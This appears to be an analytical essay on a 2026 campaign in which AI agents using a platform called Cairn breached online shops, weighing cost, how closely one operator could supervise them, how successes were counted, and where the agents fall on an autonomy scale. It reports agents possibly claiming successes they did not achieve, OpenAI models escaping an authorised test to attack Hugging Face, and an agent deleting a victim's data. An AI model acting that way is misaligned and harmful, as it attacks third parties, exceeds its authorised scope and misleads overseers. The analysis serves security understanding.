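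If a project really cost $10, each success would cost $100 and the campaign $11,000. If a project cost $5 but half of the reported successes were false, each real success would also cost $100, but total spending would not change. If both errors occurred, each real success would cost $200.

A person paid $20 an hour would cost $460 for 23 hours, not counting time spent on the nine shops where the attack failed. Even if NorForge's estimate were wrong by a factor of several, the agents would still have been much cheaper than human hackers.

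The estimate covers only the use of language models, not the servers, the target list or the operator's own time. It measures what the tokens were worth, but an operator using stolen access keys would have paid nothing for them.

Five dollars over 23 hours is about 22 cents an hour. Successful projects may have cost more than the average, but the rate still seems low for agents working without a break. The agents may have used cheap models, or a project may have spent much of its 23 hours waiting. The published figures do not show which.

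### How closely one person could have watched

Reuters's count of 1,200 sites covers about three weeks, or 504 hours. A single operator working around the clock would have had about 25 minutes per site, and one working eight hours every day would have had a little over eight minutes.

Twenty-five minutes is enough to read a summary and perhaps type a hint. It is under 2% of a 23-hour project.

The attacks also overlapped. If 110 projects succeeded and each ran for 23 hours, they add up to 2,530 hours, or five times the length of the campaign. On average, then, about five projects that would eventually succeed were running at any moment, day and night. The failed projects come on top of that, and how many there were at once depends on how long they ran:

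| If a failed project ran for | Projects running at once, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 |
| 10 hours | 25 |
| 23 hours | 50 |

Each project could have several agents, so the number of agents at work may have been higher still.

These calculations assume that there was one operator and that projects ran without long pauses. Three people working eight-hour shifts could have spent the 25 minutes on every site and still had time to sleep. If the agents were idle for half of the 23 hours, five successful projects would still have been open at once, but only two or three would have been active, so the operator would have had less to follow.

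A third and more important assumption behind the 25-minute figure is that the operator divided their time equally among the projects, which a sensible person would not do. An operator who could tell in advance which 110 projects would succeed, and ignored the rest, could have spent four and a half hours on each, or an hour and a half if they worked eight-hour days. The arithmetic therefore rules out one person directing all of the attacks step by step, but the operator could still have helped substantially with the successful ones. Only the hints on the panels could show whether they did.

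The campaign in the Unit 42 report was small enough to supervise much more closely. Unit 42's investigators believe that one operator or a small team attacked 19 organisations within two weeks. One person working around the clock would have had more than 17 hours for each.

### What counted as a success

A Cairn project counts as successful when the model working on it decides it has met the goal. The success rate therefore depends on the model's honesty and competence, and on what the operator asked for.

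A Taiwanese news report on NorForge's findings, 林 (Lin, 2026), *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄*, explains that some projects stopped once the agents had confirmed a weakness, while others aimed at access that the hacker could use later. In the first kind of project, the agents could report success without having taken control of anything. In Amazon's case, the operator set a stricter goal, the ability to run commands on the target's machine, so any project that truly met it was a break-in.

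The October operator's goal, exploitable access to shopping sites, falls somewhere in between. An agent might reasonably mark it as met after planting a backdoor, or after showing that a weakness would let someone in. Satter describes all of the 100 or more companies as breached, and Reuters read the records itself, but the same thing may not have happened to each company.

The count could be too high or too low. Agents may have misread a server's response and marked a goal as met when it wasn't. They may also have found a usable way in but run out of time before recognising it, or the operator may have stopped a project too soon. Overcounting seems more likely, because agents are told to reach the goal and nothing in Cairn's cycle, as Fagerland describes it, requires anyone else to check that they did.

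### What NorForge checked directly

NorForge tested at least one of the claims. Lin writes that NorForge's researchers picked a project marked as complete, visited the website of a large hardware-parts vendor, and found that the backdoor page described in the record still opened. EconoTimes also describes this as one confirmed intrusion. Radar Digital refers to verified "examples", so there may have been others.

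This is good evidence about that vendor, because an agent's false claim of success would not put a page on the vendor's server. It is much weaker evidence about the other hundred or so companies. If only half of the claims were true, a single random check would still come out positive half the time. Neither Lin nor EconoTimes says that the vendor was one of AIA0001's targets, so the check may even concern another group's activity.

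The passwords and access keys on the panels provide a second test. NorForge's researchers identified hundreds of them, and an automated tool classified 11% as valid, according to Radar Digital. Even if there were only 200, about 22 would work, and the agents could not have made those up.

The remaining 89% could also have been real, since a company may have changed a password after the agents found it, and a checking tool may be unable to test some kinds of secret. A valid secret also does not prove a break-in, because some of the secrets on the panels came from the operators themselves. The 11% appears to cover all of the panels NorForge examined, including those of other groups.

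### What the companies said

Statements from the victims matter because the companies can examine their own servers. Reuters got five responses that it could report.

SharkNinja confirmed that its product support site had been hacked. Two smaller businesses, which Satter does not name, acknowledged that they had been compromised. Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" after the incident but did not say what had happened. Cummins confirmed the least, telling Reuters and The Verge only that it was investigating a report about its vendor's site. That report may have come from the journalists.

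Out of more than 100 companies, four acknowledged an incident and a fifth was looking into one. The other victims listed in the records did not return Reuters's messages. Their silence is weak evidence for or against a break-in, because companies have legal and commercial reasons not to discuss one with a reporter, and a small shop may not have known about it.

The four acknowledgements are still some evidence that the agents did not invent most of their successes. If they had, Reuters would have expected at least some companies to check and reply that nothing had happened, and Satter reports no such denial. But companies that found nothing may have been less likely to reply.

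The published statements support the claim that agents breached some of these sites. None describes how the intruders got in, so they neither confirm nor contradict the panels' account of how the agents did it.

### What is known about stolen data

Reuters could not determine how much data the intruders took, if any. Deere said it had "no indication" of access to sensitive information, which does not rule out access that its systems failed to record. SharkNinja's product support site may have held little worth stealing.

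Among the victims of Cairn users in general, passwords and keys did leak from the unlocked panels. The affected companies were harmed regardless of what the hacker did next, because a second criminal could have copied the same password. It is unknown how many of AIA0001's victims this affected.

The number of breached companies is a poor guide to how much was stolen. Satter notes that in the campaign Gambit documented in September, the attackers breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records. The October attackers breached about four times as many companies, but the documented loss was far smaller.

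NorForge said in October that it was working with Reuters to notify the affected organisations and trying to get the malicious panels taken offline. The November reports on Cairn dealt with other campaigns. Zeljka Zorz counts Amazon as the fourth security company in about two months to document real attacks using Cairn. These reports make it more believable that agents using Cairn can break into well-defended organisations, but they add no confirmed victims to the October list.

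## How autonomous the agents were

Fagerland told Reuters that his discovery was real-life evidence that commercially available AI agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. As Satter words it, this is a claim about what agents can do, so one good example would support it, even if the operator had helped with most of the October break-ins. Calling the whole campaign autonomous would require evidence about the typical attack.

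It also matters what the agents were free to decide. An agent can work without human help and still not choose its goal, just as a taxi driver whose passenger sleeps through the journey chooses the route but not the destination.

### Who chose the ends

The operator chose to target online shops and set the goal of gaining usable access. Nothing published suggests that the agents would have attacked anyone without those orders.

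The October agents were doing what their operator wanted. By contrast, no human asked for the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, cites that incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an authorised security evaluation and attacked the platform. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, but the test did not include attacking another company.

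The agents set some smaller goals themselves, such as finding another way into a company when they couldn't break into its main application. Leaving backdoors may have been another.

### Who chose the steps

The agents mostly worked out for themselves how to break into each shop, because the operator's stock text was not tailored to any one of them. This is the best-supported part of the case that the agents were highly autonomous.

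The operator's outline of preferred tactics may have saved the agents some searching, though agents can sometimes manage without one. In the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 investigated, the attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, according to Mirko Zorz, and still got access or data at 10 organisations. But they had also added a package of hacking know-how that the public version of Cairn lacks, so they were supplying a lot of expertise through the software even when they typed almost nothing.

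There is no report of such an addition in the October campaign. If there was one, the agents deserve less credit for their choices than the short instruction suggests.

### Who stepped in while the agents worked

The October operator is not known to have given the agents any hints. Fagerland mentions hints when he explains how Cairn works, which shows only that the operator could have used them. Satter mentions none. But there is no known count of hints across the 1,100 projects, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that the operator gave none.

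The time available is better evidence. Even without sleeping, a single operator had about 25 minutes per site, which was enough to help the agents occasionally but not to direct them step by step.

A human can also intervene without typing a hint, by stopping a project or restarting it with a different model, as the attackers in the Unit 42 case appear to have done. Each attempt may have run without help, but between attempts a human had looked at the result and decided that the target was worth another try. If the October operator worked this way, each project would look like an unassisted attack when read alone, and the human's direction would be visible only when all the projects were read together.

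Fagerland and Reuters would probably also have missed any help that the operator gave outside the panels.

### Whether any one break-in proves the claim

Proving Fagerland's claim would require a complex, real break-in carried out without human help. None of the publicly described break-ins is known to meet all three conditions.

| Break-in | Was it complex? | Did anyone confirm it outside Cairn? | Do we know that no human helped? |
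|---|---|---|---|
| The big unnamed company | Yes | Not as far as is known | No |
| The hardware-parts vendor | Not reported | Yes, NorForge opened the backdoor page | No |
| SharkNinja's product support site | Not reported | Yes, SharkNinja did | No |

The agents probably did complete at least one difficult break-in without human help. Otherwise, every one of the hundred or so reported break-ins would have to be easy, nonexistent or done with human help. That is unlikely, but an operator who helped only when the agents were stuck could have produced nearly the same pattern, since agents are more likely to get stuck on hard targets. The complete record of one difficult project, matched with the victim's server logs, would be much stronger evidence than anything published so far.

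"From start to finish" needs a qualification too. In October it can only mean from receiving a task to gaining access.

### A scale based on what is left for the user

Researchers have proposed several scales for grading agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without the user's involvement. The user is the human or AI that makes the initial request. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the role the user still plays.

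They illustrate the levels with an agent that helps to write a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, its tools and the request are the same every time:

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests searches and summarises articles on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work between them. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
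| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for advice. The user can comment, pause it and request changes. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password, or when an action needs approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can watch, or switch it off. |

"Operator" has a special meaning at level 1. The operator of the October campaign was clearly not an operator in that sense.

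Every level begins with a request, so the request does not affect the level. The level depends only on who chooses the steps and who intervenes, so an agent can be at level 5 even though a human chose its goal.

An agent's level of autonomy is also separate from its capability. A very capable agent is at a low level if it has to check with its user before every action, and a weak agent can be at level 5 if it does a simple job alone.

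### Where the October agents belong

One person could not have shared the work on more than 1,200 sites in the time available, which rules out levels 1 and 2 for the campaign as a whole. Choosing among the other three levels is harder because Cairn has features of more than one.

A hint in Cairn is much like the comments a level 3 user can make. But level 3 agents also ask for advice, and level 4 agents stop to get a password or permission. Fagerland's description of the working cycle doesn't mention the agents doing either. When level 5 agents hit an obstacle, they keep trying or find a way around it, as the October agents did at the big unnamed company.

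Strictly speaking, Cairn is not a level 5 system, because its users can influence the work by adding hints. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a level 5 user can only turn the system off. Still, level 5 best describes how a typical October project seems to have run, because the operator could add hints but is not known to have done so. If a program was feeding in the tasks, the operator may not have been there when a project began.

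Feng and colleagues also propose grading agents with a test they call an assisted evaluation. The agents attempt a set of tasks alone. If they do not succeed often enough, a user gives them a little help, then more, until they do. Their level depends on the least help they needed.

The October campaign resembles the first round of such a test, with real companies as the tasks. About 10% of the projects succeeded, so the agents would pass if the pass mark were 5% and fail if it were 50%. A company whose agent handled only 10% of refunds correctly would put a human back in charge, but the same rate may be enough for a criminal who pays about $50 per success.

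For the shops, it makes little difference whether the agents were at level 4 or 5. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed can be about as risky as one that needs no approval. An operator with 25 minutes per site has time to approve more than one request.

Evidence of the following kinds would change the placement or make it firmer:

| If it turned out that | The best placement would be |
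|---|---|
| Most successful projects had no hints, restarts or outside help | Level 5, with much more confidence |
| The agents often waited for a password or permission | Level 4 |
| The operator regularly suggested what to try next | Level 3 |
| The operator carried out parts of the break-ins personally | Level 2 for those break-ins |
| The operator helped only with a few difficult targets | Level 5 for most projects, lower for the few |

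The last possibility would matter most for Fagerland's claim, which was about the complex intrusions. Those might not have been at level 5 even if the campaign was at level 5 on average.

The meaning of an autonomy level depends on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, describes one in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", whereas on Feng and colleagues' user-based scale the human is the consultant, at level 3. Level 5 is similar on both scales, and *Defining AI Agents* describes it on the first as fully autonomous AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the user-based scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

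### How other campaigns divided the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the attackers used AI to perform 80–90% of the campaign, and that humans were needed only at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

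Those humans stepped in during the work, which suggests level 4, or level 3 if they gave directions as well as permission. In the October campaign, the human decisions we know about came before the agents started, so the October agents seem more autonomous, but we can't tell from the numbers by how much.

The share of the work done by agents depends on whether one counts steps, hours or important decisions. Suppose that agents take 495 small steps in an attack over 23 hours, and a human takes five steps in half an hour. The agents do 99% of the steps and 98% of the hours. But if the human's five steps are among the ten most important decisions, the agents make only half of those decisions.

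Counts of decisions have a similar problem. In an attack on 1,200 sites, "five decisions" could mean five in total or five for each site, which would be 6,000. The person counting also has to judge which decisions were critical and whether to include those made before the attack began. Satter's statement that the October hacker did "almost none of the work" is not a measurement, so comparing it with Anthropic's 80–90% can't show which campaign was more automated.

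Gambit Security reported two campaigns in the months before October. In August it found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI tool belonging to SpaceX, to break into seven organisations. Satter describes the case in one sentence and does not say how the humans and the tool divided the work, so his account is not enough to assign it an autonomy level.

The September case is much closer to the October campaign. Sela writes that the attacker ran the three programs "almost entirely unattended" and that they carried out nearly every step of the attacks, working on up to tens of companies a day. Sela counts at least 27 companies compromised "to varying degrees" between 10 and 15 September alone. Satter's count is 25, and neither explains the difference.

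That attacker had given the agents a playbook, and some of its instructions could cause a victim to lose data. In at least one case, an agent's clean-up routine did destroy a victim's data. So although the agents had little supervision, they had not made up the procedure themselves. Requiring human approval for each serious action might have prevented the deletion, but it would not have made the deletion easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "autonomy" for how humans and agents share control and "agency" for what the agent's actions can reach, and counts reversibility as part of agency. Under these definitions, how closely an agent is supervised does not determine how much damage it is able to do.

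The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company TrendAI into three operations, with no evidence of a shared operator. They show how much the human share can vary:

- In the most automated one, 44 agents on an open-source platform called CyberStrikeAI divided up the attack, from first investigation to stealing data and writing reports. At least 19 organisations were targets.
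- In another, a human led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building. It lasted 24 days.
- In the third, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, in at least six campaigns between January and October.

TrendAI concluded that the CyberStrikeAI reports came from a structured process because they all had the same format and an index of evidence. This is a good indication of who wrote the reports, but it doesn't show how autonomous the agents were, because a platform can automate every stage and still wait for a human's permission between stages. The number of agents doesn't show this either, since 44 agents that all need approval are less autonomous than one that doesn't.

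Using the user-based scale for all of these cases is rough, but it avoids comparing percentages with counts:

| Campaign | Reported human involvement once the AI was at work | Rough level |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign | 3 or 4 |
| Seven organisations, August 2026 | Not stated by Satter | Unclear |
| Online retailers, September 2026 | Almost none | 5, or close to it |
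| Online shops, October 2026 | No known hints | 5 in practice |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | Approvals, if any, not reported | 4 or 5 |
| TrendAI's other two cases | Humans led the attacks | 1 or 2 |

### Doubts about claims of autonomy

Security critics were sceptical of Anthropic's account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. One reason for caution is that Anthropic was reporting on the use of its own product, from records that outsiders could not see. The October evidence is better in this respect because Reuters read the panels itself, but it lacks the model provider's records that Anthropic had.

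Security companies such as NorForge, which sells AI security, also benefit commercially from frightening reports about AI attackers. That is a reason to check NorForge's conclusions, but the limit on how much one person could have supervised follows from Reuters's count of sites, not from NorForge's judgement.

A more substantial dispute is about whether to call the attacks complex. Mirko Zorz reports that Unit 42 concluded AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. TrendAI similarly said that attackers now have a bigger workforce, but that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Fagerland's praise for the agents' work at the big unnamed company suggests otherwise.

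They may all be right about what they saw. Suppose one attack in a hundred involves real ingenuity. Someone who studies 25 operations, as Unit 42 did, would have a 78% chance of seeing none, while someone with access to 1,100 projects would expect to see about 11. Fagerland's example may be genuine but unusual. In that case, most of the harm would come from large numbers of ordinary attacks, and the usual defences would still stop many of them.

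Human skill may also matter more than the word "autonomous" implies. Cisco Talos thinks that the era of agentic attackers "has effectively arrived", but it also found that the sophistication of people's AI use varied widely with their own knowledge. A skilled operator can contribute a lot by choosing good targets and a sensible goal before leaving the agents to work alone.

*Defining AI Agents* repeats an earlier judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The October campaign, like the September one, is probably a counterexample if "fully autonomous" means completing a difficult task without help. It is not a counterexample if the term means that an agent chooses its own purposes.

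The agents' autonomy matters because the scale of a campaign depends partly on how much human attention each attack needs. An operator who must spend two hours on every site can attack at most 12 a day, and the October agents were attacking more than 50 a day. Some people in the industry still consider the argument about autonomy a distraction. In *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, a sponsored article, DeBolt (2026), the president of the threat intelligence company Intel 471, says security leaders should ask where AI changes the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. That is reasonable advice for someone protecting a shop, which needs the same repairs whether or not a human typed a hint.
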